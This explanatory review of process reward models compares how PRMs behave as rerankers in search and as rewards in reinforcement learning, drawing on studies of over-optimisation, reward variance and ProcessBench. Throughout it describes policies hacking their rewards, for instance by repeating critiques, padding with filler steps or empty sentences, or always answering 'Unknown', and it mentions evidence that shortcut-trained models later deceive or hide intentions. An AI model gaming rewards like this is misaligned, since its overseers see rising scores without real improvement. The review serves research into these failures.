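In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of process reward and found none that worked. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two artificial tasks, one using chains of price equations and the other chains of logical rules. About half of the problems had no valid solution, and the model had to recognise this.

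Liu and colleagues divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, or combined the two rewards with weights. For the process reward, they tried a language model's judgement, a rule that checked the values of intermediate variables, and measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal with any model on either task. They also found that a plausible reward for one task didn't suit the other.

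This failure seems different from reward hacking, because one of the rewards that failed compared intermediate values with known ones, which leaves a policy few scoring errors to exploit. Rewarding only the final answer also failed on the price problems, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time and so were right on exactly half. But the problems were learnable. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them rose from 50.0% to 99.3% when the team added a correct worked solution to each group of samples. Liu and colleagues give no results for the process rewards, so their appendix doesn't show how close any of the designs came to working.

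Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, observed reward hacking. Their policy was a judge that compared two answers, wrote critiques and chose the one it judged better. With only two choices, a judge can often guess correctly. The team found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models. They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled those of human reviewers.

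The team first measured recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the policy also made. The policy then wrote far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The team switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's critiques that match a human one. In long runs, the policy learned to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

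A policy can raise its reward by repeating a critique if the scorer counts each copy. Suppose a human reviewer makes three points, and the policy writes five critiques, of which two match. Recall is 2/3, precision is 2/5 and F1 is 0.50. If the policy adds five copies of one matching critique, precision rises to 7/10 and F1 to 0.68. Wang and colleagues gave their reward only for an F1 above 0.5, so the repetition would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

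To address repetition in the critiques, the developers told the language model that compared them to check for it first. They kept the process reward because judges trained with it did better on held-out data than judges trained on outcomes alone, with a steady lead after about 70 updates.

### How strong is this evidence?

Only some of these reports describe a process reward that failed, and fewer describe one that a policy hacked.

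| Report | Tried process rewards in training? | Reported that a policy hacked them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes | Yes, but without results |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Doesn't mention trying them | No |
| Qwen's *QwQ-32B* | Doesn't mention trying them | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, many designs | No, they found no useful signal |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for critiques | Yes, and they repaired the reward |

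Kimi k1.5 and QwQ-32B are strong reasoning models that were trained without a PRM. Neither team published a comparison, so their results don't show that adding a PRM would have made either model worse.

DeepSeek's account is first-hand evidence from an experienced team, but it is too brief to identify the cause of the failure. It omits the PRM's size, the source of its labels and how the team turned step scores into a reward. If the team added the scores, for instance, their policy may have padded its solutions as Gao and colleagues' policy did, and a different way of combining them might have prevented the padding.

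DeepSeek's attempts with PRMs may also have failed partly because of the policy, if the team used a small model. The team made these attempts early in the project. Its first reinforcement learning experiments, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and clear gains came only with larger models. The paper doesn't specify which models the team used to test PRMs.

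*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess an answer and check it instead of deriving it. The paper recommends penalising bad reasoning as well as wrong answers. The Kimi team had a similar concern about guessing, so they removed multiple-choice and true/false questions from their training problems, along with any question that a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. DeepSeek, however, kept 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in its training data.

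Both companies left out mathematical proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check. DeepSeek later returned to proofs with DeepSeekMath-V2, which it trained using judgements of whole proofs. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used step-level rewards to train MiniMax-M2.

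## Why do search and training need different properties from a scorer?

DeepSeek's PRM reranked answers well but didn't improve training enough to justify the extra compute, and many smaller experiments had the same result. This can happen even when the scorer's accuracy stays the same. Training can move the policy further than search does, it uses the size of the scores as well as their order, and it produces kinds of text that the scorer has never seen. It also often has an answer key, which search on new problems lacks.

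### How far each use moves the policy

Best-of-n can make any solution at most n times as likely as it was before. To see why, rank everything the policy might write by score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's output that a given solution outscores. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which never exceeds n. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the KL divergence between best-of-n's output and the original policy's:

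$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the policy, and best-of-60,000 only 10.

This formula is an upper limit on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a policy has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact for long solutions, which a policy rarely writes twice in the same words. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar limits for other measures of distance.

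Guided search can move further from the base model while generating the same amount of text. Beirami and colleagues analyse a simple version that samples n candidates for each step and keeps the best one. The limit applies to each step separately, so the total limit grows with the number of steps. With 4 candidates for each of 10 steps, it is 6.4 nats, about the same as for best-of-1,600, although the search generates only as much text as four full solutions. This may be one reason why beam search exploited its PRM at budgets where best-of-n still worked.

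Training has no built-in limit of this kind, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Doubling n in best-of-n adds about 0.7 nats of divergence, while doubling the number of training updates roughly quadruples it.

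### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising a policy against a reward model affects the quality of the policy's answers. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers to a general request the large model would score higher. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true quality.

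In both uses, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d).$$

The coefficients in each formula depend on the reward model. The first describes the early gain, and the second describes how quickly errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller second coefficient, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

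The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The difference is much larger in terms of samples and updates:

- If best-of-n peaks at 1,000 samples, its curve implies that it would lose the whole gain only at about 50 billion samples.
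- If a training run peaks after 1,000 updates and $d$ keeps growing at a steady rate, its curve implies that it would lose the whole gain after about 2,700 updates.

These figures are extrapolated from the fitted curves. Still, a user of best-of-n is unlikely to go far past the peak by accident, whereas a training run can do so if it lasts a few times longer than it should.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. These figures alone don't show that training exploits a scorer more, and the researchers warn against using KL to compare different methods. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of wording that doesn't affect scores, increase KL without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they compared the methods at equal scores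 from the small reward model, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality. Training can therefore improve quality more than best-of-n does with an imperfect scorer, provided that it stops before over-optimisation reverses the gain.

The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL. In the earlier PRM experiment, by contrast, the larger policy collapsed much sooner.

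*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimising a scorer that learned from a given amount of data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows as

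$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation can't help. Ten times as much data raises the useful budget by only log 10, or 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples.

The experiments on the dependence on data used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest scorer, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, so this test barely separates the two. Reweighting the samples to imitate an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty gave a similar pattern. No policy was trained, so the result doesn't show that real training follows the same law.

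All of these curves describe scorers of whole answers. A PRM used for best-of-n might well behave similarly, since it also gives each solution one score. Training with a PRM adds a difficulty that the curves don't measure.

### The zero point of the scores

Reranking usually needs only the order of the solutions. Squaring scores between 0 and 1, or subtracting 0.5 from each, doesn't change which solution ranks highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments and note that this "does not affect BoN [best-of-n] at all".

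When step scores are added up, the zero point matters. A solution with four steps that each score 0.9 totals 3.6, while one with ten steps that each score 0.6 totals 6.0. Subtracting 0.5 from every step score changes the totals to 1.6 and 1.0, which reverses the ranking.

| Rule | Four steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.6 | Preferred solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 3.6 | 6.0 | Longer |
| Sum, after subtracting 0.5 from each step | 1.6 | 1.0 | Shorter |
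| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 | Shorter |
| Minimum, after subtracting 0.5 from each step | 0.4 | 0.1 | Shorter |

Subtracting the same amount from every step's score doesn't change how the PRM ranks the steps. But subtracting 0.5 takes 2.0 from the four-step solution and 5.0 from the ten-step one, which reverses their order. The two sums are equal when the program subtracts 0.4. The policy gets more reward for the longer solution if the program subtracts less than that, and for the shorter one if it subtracts more. The zero point therefore determines whether an extra step raises or lowers the sum. With ordinary scores between 0 and 1, an extra step never lowers it, which is why filler steps increased the reward.

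A reward for a whole solution doesn't have this problem. Adding 0.5 to every solution's reward also adds 0.5 to the group average, and the two cancel when GRPO subtracts the average. If 0.5 is added to every step's reward instead, the additions cancel only if all solutions have the same number of steps.

Normalising step scores within a group, as *DeepSeekMath* does, chooses a zero point but not a stable one. If the group consists of the two solutions above, the average step score is 0.69. Subtracting it gives the short solution a total of 0.86 and the long one −0.86. If the group also contains two poor solutions with ten steps at 0.1 each, the average falls to 0.34. The short solution then totals 2.2 and the long one 2.6. The preference between two unchanged solutions has flipped because of what else the policy happened to write. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but this doesn't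 affect the order.)

Taking the minimum score, as Cheng and colleagues do, avoids the length problem. The size of the scores still matters if the training reward also includes a point for the right answer, because it determines how much the scores count relative to that point.

A few search methods have the same weakness as the sum. Weighted best-of-n adds the scores of all solutions that share an answer. In the earlier example, it returned 84 (0.6 + 0.5) rather than 83.33 (0.8). If the program first subtracts 0.4 from every score, the totals become 0.3 and 0.4, so it returns 83.33.

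### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

A scorer can rank every solution correctly and still be a poor reward. Suppose it gives a right solution 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49. Best-of-n picks the right one, just as it would if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. In training, the advantages relative to the average score are ±0.01 for the first pair of scores and ±0.4 for the second, so a plain policy update is 40 times smaller with the first pair.

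Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this effect through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a policy's own outputs receive:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

The variance of the scores is half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the right order, whatever the size of the gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit on training time therefore rises by a factor of 10. The paper also shows that a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n outputs.

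Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model to follow general instructions. A strong reward model defined the true reward, and five weaker reward models learned from its preferences on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and outputs from a public dataset. The team also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the scorers on a common scale so that a larger variance would reflect better separation between outputs.

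| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate scorers. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned scorer worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a scorer's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's outputs. These correlations come from only a handful of scorers, one of which was built to be accurate but improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is not a reason to prefer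 inaccurate scorers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A scorer that speeds up training doesn't necessarily lead to a better final result. Razin and colleagues found that in longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with a learned scorer and could start to fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the scorer with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the scorer was inaccurate.

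Some algorithms compensate for a narrow spread in scores. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same advantages as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. This restores the size of the update, but a difference of 0.02 then has as much effect as one of 0.8, even when the small difference is only noise in the scorer.

Spread is also a reason to want a PRM in training. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. The variance is 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time and only 0.001 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts, like the tangent problem in the first section. A PRM can still separate better failed attempts from worse ones, but the verifiable reward is 0 for all of them, so nothing corrects the PRM if it ranks them wrongly.

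### A policy that changes in response to the scorer

Before using a PRM for search, a team can test it on the kind of text it will score by sampling solutions from the fixed policy, labeling some of them and measuring the PRM's errors. Later samples will come from the same distribution if the problems are similar.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a scorer's error as its average squared error on the base policy's samples. This measurement also limits the error under best-of-n. Since best-of-n makes no solution more than n times as likely, the average squared error on the solutions it picks is at most n times as large. For example, a scorer that is typically off by 0.05 has an average squared error of 0.0025. With best-of-16, that can rise to at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2, though the real figure may be far lower.

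Testing the scorer on the original policy's samples gives much weaker protection in training, because the policy may learn to write text that the original would almost never have written. The measured error hardly reflects how the scorer handles such text. Pan, Liang and Lin say the scorer must extrapolate, because the policy keeps moving away from the solutions in the scorer's training data. The collapse to an empty opening sentence is an extreme example.

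This shift helps explain why the over-optimisation curves turn downwards. Suppose a scorer's only fault were random noise unrelated to quality, and that quality and noise were normally distributed with equal variance. A one-point rise in score would then mean, on average, a half-point rise in true quality. Such noise makes optimisation less efficient but never makes the expected outcome worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

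A mismatch between policy and scorer also causes errors in search. Snell and colleagues' first PRM, for example, scored PaLM 2's solutions inaccurately. A search team can fix the mismatch once, but in training it returns because the policy keeps changing. High accuracy on a dataset doesn't guarantee high accuracy on the policy's outputs. In the table above, the scorer trained only on the dataset's outputs was the most accurate learned scorer on the dataset (76.2%) but the least accurate on the policy's own outputs (58.7%). Razin and colleagues report that scorers with this profile worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

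Retraining the scorer on fresh samples can reduce the gap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that retraining it for each of $k$ equal stretches of a run would raise the final true score by $\beta' d \log k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same. They didn't test this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that repeated rounds of retraining can also fail, because the policy and scorer can converge on shared blind spots.

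### What a scorer adds to an answer key

When a user asks a new question, there is no known answer to check solutions against, so even a mediocre scorer provides useful information. Suppose a policy has written one right and one wrong solution. Picking at random gives the right one 50% of the time, and using a scorer that ranks such pairs correctly 80% of the time raises this to 80%.

When training uses problems with known answers, a program can already tell right answers from wrong ones every time. The scorer is mainly useful for judging individual steps, including bad steps that happen to lead to a right answer.

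Picking answers and crediting steps require different kinds of accuracy. For example, a correct solution and an incorrect one might each have three steps, where the incorrect one contains an error only in its third.

| Scorer | Right solution | Wrong solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 |

The program picks the right solution with either scorer, whether it ranks solutions by their minimum, average or last score. Scorer A is much worse as a source of step rewards, because it gives low rewards to two correct steps. Its scores mark the solution as bad but don't show where the mistake is. A best-of-n benchmark wouldn't reveal this difference, since both scorers would get the same result.

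For tasks without an answer key, such as proofs, the scorer may be the main source of knowledge in training as well. Its mistakes matter more in these tasks because no exact reward offsets them.

### What a mistake costs

If a PRM overrates a solution during search, one user gets one wrong answer, and the error doesn't affect the next problem. If a team finds that best-of-256 is less accurate than best-of-64 on labelled problems, they can lower n.

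A scoring mistake during training changes the policy's weights, so it can affect answers to other problems too. It also affects the next round of training, because the altered policy generates the next set of solutions. Developers can undo the damage by returning to a saved copy of the policy, but they lose the computation spent since then. They also have to notice the problem first, and they can't detect it from the reward, which keeps rising.

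When training rewards a shortcut, the harm may spread beyond the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reviews evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive or conceal their intentions, sometimes even after later safety training. Search can also reward a shortcut, but it doesn't train the model to repeat it.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

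Search can over-optimise badly without changing any weights. Huang and colleagues prove that, with some imperfect scorers, best-of-n must eventually get worse as n grows. In their experiments on GSM8K, accuracy rose with n and then declined. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

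Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of samples n grows or changes direction exactly once. Their claim that hacking is inevitable overstates this result, since quality may also improve steadily. In an artificial test, they made the scorer wrong only about the top 5% of responses. From about 50 samples upwards, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. Huang and colleagues designed a more cautious selection rule whose performance doesn't decline as it draws more samples. Search, like training, can therefore benefit from a limit on how strongly it optimizes the score.

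Search and training even share an ideal policy, the one described earlier that weights each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n with a randomly varying n comes within 0.007 nats of this policy at the same expected score, if the scores are evenly distributed. Beirami and colleagues also found that ordinary best-of-n achieves nearly the best possible trade-off between score and KL.

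This common form allows a direct comparison of the limits. If each solution gets one score between 0 and 1, the ideal penalised policy can make a text at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. A $\beta$ of 0.24 gives a limit of 64, the same as for best-of-64. The penalties that developers use are much weaker:

| Limit on selection | A text becomes at most this many times as likely |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-64, or a KL penalty with $\beta$ = 0.24 | 64 |
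| KL penalty with $\beta$ = 0.1 | 22,000 |
| KL penalty with $\beta$ = 0.04, as in *Math-Shepherd* | 72 billion |

Summed step rewards can exceed 1, which raises these limits further. But a short run may stop long before nearing the ideal policy. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on the settings.

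The counter-argument is largely right about pressure and unfamiliar text, since a short, strongly penalised training run may be no more demanding of a scorer than a wide search. But if the run's reward is a sum of step scores, those scores still need a sensible zero point, and even a wide search has no known answers to check against. The table lists what each use requires.

| | Best-of-n | Guided search | Reinforcement learning |
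| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to pressure | Few overrated solutions among n ordinary samples | Few overrated candidates at any step | Few overrated texts anywhere the policy can move |
| Use of the numbers | Order of solutions, unless votes are weighted | Order of partial solutions | Gaps between scores, and the zero point if rewards add up |
| Spread | Any gap that exceeds the noise | Any gap that exceeds the noise | Clear gaps between outputs the policy often writes |
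| Text to score | Finished solutions from one policy | Unfinished solutions from one policy | Solutions from every version of the policy |
| Knowledge needed | Which solution is right | Which partial solution can still succeed | Which steps helped, if a program can check the answer |
| Cost of an error | One wrong answer | A lost path, and perhaps a wrong answer | Changed weights, which affect later answers |

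## Does success in one use predict success in the other?

Developers usually test a new PRM by measuring how much it improves best-of-n or how well it finds mistakes in solutions that people have already marked. Both tests take little compute because neither involves training a policy, so a developer who wants a training reward has to guess from them how the PRM will behave in training. That guess can be badly wrong. For example, Gao and colleagues' PRM scored filler steps low enough for reranking to reject them, but the same scores made training collapse.

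### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most widely used set of marked solutions. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared it free of errors. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the candidate solutions, mostly because no three agreed even after five had marked them.

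To pass a case, a PRM must give its first low score to the step the experts marked, or give no low scores if the solution is correct. In the class-average example, the first error is in step 2. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 pass. Scores of 0.98, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 fail because the first low score comes at step 3. Yet best-of-n would probably reject the solution with either set of scores.

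The benchmark measures accuracy on flawed solutions ($a$) and on correct ones ($b$), then combines the two into a harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which a PRM locates the error and the share of correct solutions it accepts, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A PRM that locates the error in 4 of 10 flawed solutions and accepts 9 of 10 correct ones has an F1 of 55%, while the ordinary average is 65%. A PRM that accepts everything has an F1 of 0. One PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data came close to that on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark. It accepted 95% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7%.

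The experts also found wrong steps in 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Why best-of-n can favour scorers that judge the answer

Best-of-n counts a choice as correct if the final answer is right. A PRM may correctly reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step, but if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer, its choice counts as wrong. A scorer that misses bad steps but recognises answers that are likely to be right avoids this penalty.

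Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team noticed the problem when the two tests gave conflicting results for their own PRMs. They trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter PRM on different labels. The best-of-8 column shows average accuracy on seven sets of problems.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled completions, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
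| A language model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Sampled completions, *Math-Shepherd*'s data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The PRMs in the first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but the fourth came last on both. The best-of-8 differences are also small, and a majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four PRMs. The evidence that best-of-8 scores barely reflect skill at finding errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fall as that skill improves.

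To test their explanation, the Qwen team took the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human labels found it in 38.2% (averaged over the four parts of the benchmark). The team also found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The team regard this as a shift from judging steps to judging outcomes. However, a low score on the last step is reasonable for a scorer that estimates eventual success, because a wrong solution has no steps left in which to recover.

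An ORM provides the clearest evidence that best-of-n scores don't measure how well a model judges individual steps. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 68.9% in best-of-8, and the team's final PRM, which is the same size, scored 69.3%. But the ORM's F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, about half the PRM's 78.3. With 64 samples and a slightly different set of tests, the ORM scored 60.5% and the PRM 59.2%.

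To improve the labels, the team filtered out solutions on which the sampled completions and the judge disagreed, which left about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, built the same way from a larger pool, improved on both tests, with 67.6% in best-of-8 and an F1 of 73.5. The team recommend reporting a step-level test alongside best-of-n. They didn't use either PRM as a training reward, and they list the best way to do so as an open question.

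### Do strong reasoning models need a separate scorer?

High scores on ProcessBench don't require step labels. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, asked reasoning models to read each solution and name the first wrong step. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, both above the 78.3 of Qwen's largest PRM. Developers had trained both reasoning models in mathematics with rewards for final answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size as QwQ-32B, scored 49.3. The reasoning models could write out a long analysis before answering, which gave them an advantage over the PRMs, which score each step directly.

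Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers alone and tested it during training. Its accuracy and its ability to find errors improved together, and on GSM8K and MATH most of the improvement came within the first 80 steps. Some of this early gain may have come from the model learning to follow instructions, but the result suggests that learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions.

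The largest Qwen PRM added almost nothing over majority vote when it reranked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. In 24 comparisons, covering three competitions and sample sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64, the PRM won two, lost five and tied 17. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the differences there amount to a single problem. The PRM clearly didn't justify the extra computation, though the paper's claim that PRMs often do worse than voting is too strong.

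When each model scored its own solutions instead, it beat the vote in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the rest. But a model with a good average on ProcessBench could still make serious errors on hard problems. On one problem from a Chinese olympiad, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were right. A policy in training would meet many such problems, and it would learn little from a model that approved nearly every attempt.

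### The same scorers in search and in training

Few studies put the same scorers to both uses. One that does is by Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, who introduce conditional reward modelling (CRM). Their scorer predicts $h_t$, the probability that the solution goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was sound until then. The probability that the whole solution is right, and the reward for each step, are

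$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t), \qquad r_t = \log(1 - h_t).$$

The step rewards add up to $\log S$, so the return reflects the solution's chance of success. An extra step can't raise the return because no reward is above zero. A filler step with a score $1 - h_t$ of 0.13 would lower it by about 2.

The team compared CRM with an ordinary PRM and PQM, a scorer that learns to rank the steps within a solution. All three learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s data. The second study in the table, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared two scorers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The CRM rows give accuracy on MATH-500, and the last two rows give averages over three sets of problems. A dash means the study has no comparable figure.

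| Scorer | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 | Best-of-128 | Beam search | After training with the scorer alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PRM | – | 54.2% | 54.6% | 60.1% | 71.6%, hacked |
| PQM | – | 53.2% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 72.0%, hacked |
| CRM | – | 53.0% | 56.6% | 64.1% | 77.8%, stable |
| CRM, with $1 - h_t$ as the reward | – | 53.0% | 56.6% | 64.1% | 71.4%, hacked |
| Supervised PRM | – | 60.0% | – | – | Collapsed too early to test |
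| Unsupervised PRM | 48 | 60.1% | – | – | 54.3%, stable |

For the first three scorers, best-of-128 and beam search give the same order as training, but best-of-8 gives the opposite order. A developer using best-of-8 would have chosen the ordinary PRM. The 1.2-point gap there is only six problems, so it could be due to chance. The agreement elsewhere is also weak evidence, because three scorers would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. Averaged over all six training benchmarks, the ordinary PRM finished slightly ahead of PQM (36.9% against 36.6%). The scorers also differ between columns, because the best-of-n and beam search versions of each method used different base models.

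The gap in search results was a poor predictor of the gap after training. CRM led PQM by 0.8 points in best-of-128 and by 5.8 points after training. When policies were trained with the ordinary PRM or PQM, reward rose while accuracy fell, and the policies filled their answers with repeated lines. The CRM policy averaged 48.5% over the six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for one trained on verifiable rewards.

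The fourth row is the most informative, because it changes only the training reward. The logarithm doesn't affect how CRM ranks steps, and the score for a whole solution is $S$ in both cases, so any test that uses only these rankings, such as reranking or beam search, would give identical results for the two rewards. Yet training with $1 - h_t$ led to hacking, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 13.3%, compared with 43.3% with the logarithm. But the logarithm wasn't enough by itself, since training also failed when Zhang, Shan and colleagues applied it to the scores of the ordinary PRM and PQM.

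### When two scorers tie

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two scorers that nearly tied in reranking. Both were trained on the solutions in PRM800K, but only the supervised one used the human labels. To train the other, the researchers put a plus sign after each step before a proposed error and a minus sign after the error. They then measured the probability a language model assigned to these marks, taking about 13 solutions together, and trained the PRM to propose error positions that made the marks probable.

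The supervised and unsupervised PRMs tied in best-of-8, but only the supervised PRM caused the early collapse of Qwen2.5-Math-7B described above. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM averaged 54.3%, slightly more than the 52.6% for the policy trained with verifiable rewards.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a third PRM with supervised learning on labels generated by the unsupervised one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the original supervised PRM had led to empty answers. The third PRM also led to hacking, but the policy wrote its complete solution as a single step. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of the labels than on the training method. Best-of-8 hadn't revealed any difference between the original two PRMs.

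Best-of-8 hardly separated the other PRMs in the study either. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although the Qwen team measured ProcessBench F1 scores from 26.6 to 73.5 for six of them. ProcessBench is also an unreliable guide to training. The unsupervised PRM's F1 of 48 is far below the 73.5 of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which rewarded an empty opening sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. The two training runs show that a PRM with a high F1 can still fail completely, but they don't show that the less accurate PRM is the better reward, because they used different policies, problems and ways of combining step scores.

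In a third study, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM that estimates how likely each step is to break a sound solution or repair a broken one. It beat Qwen's PRM in both uses, by an average of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

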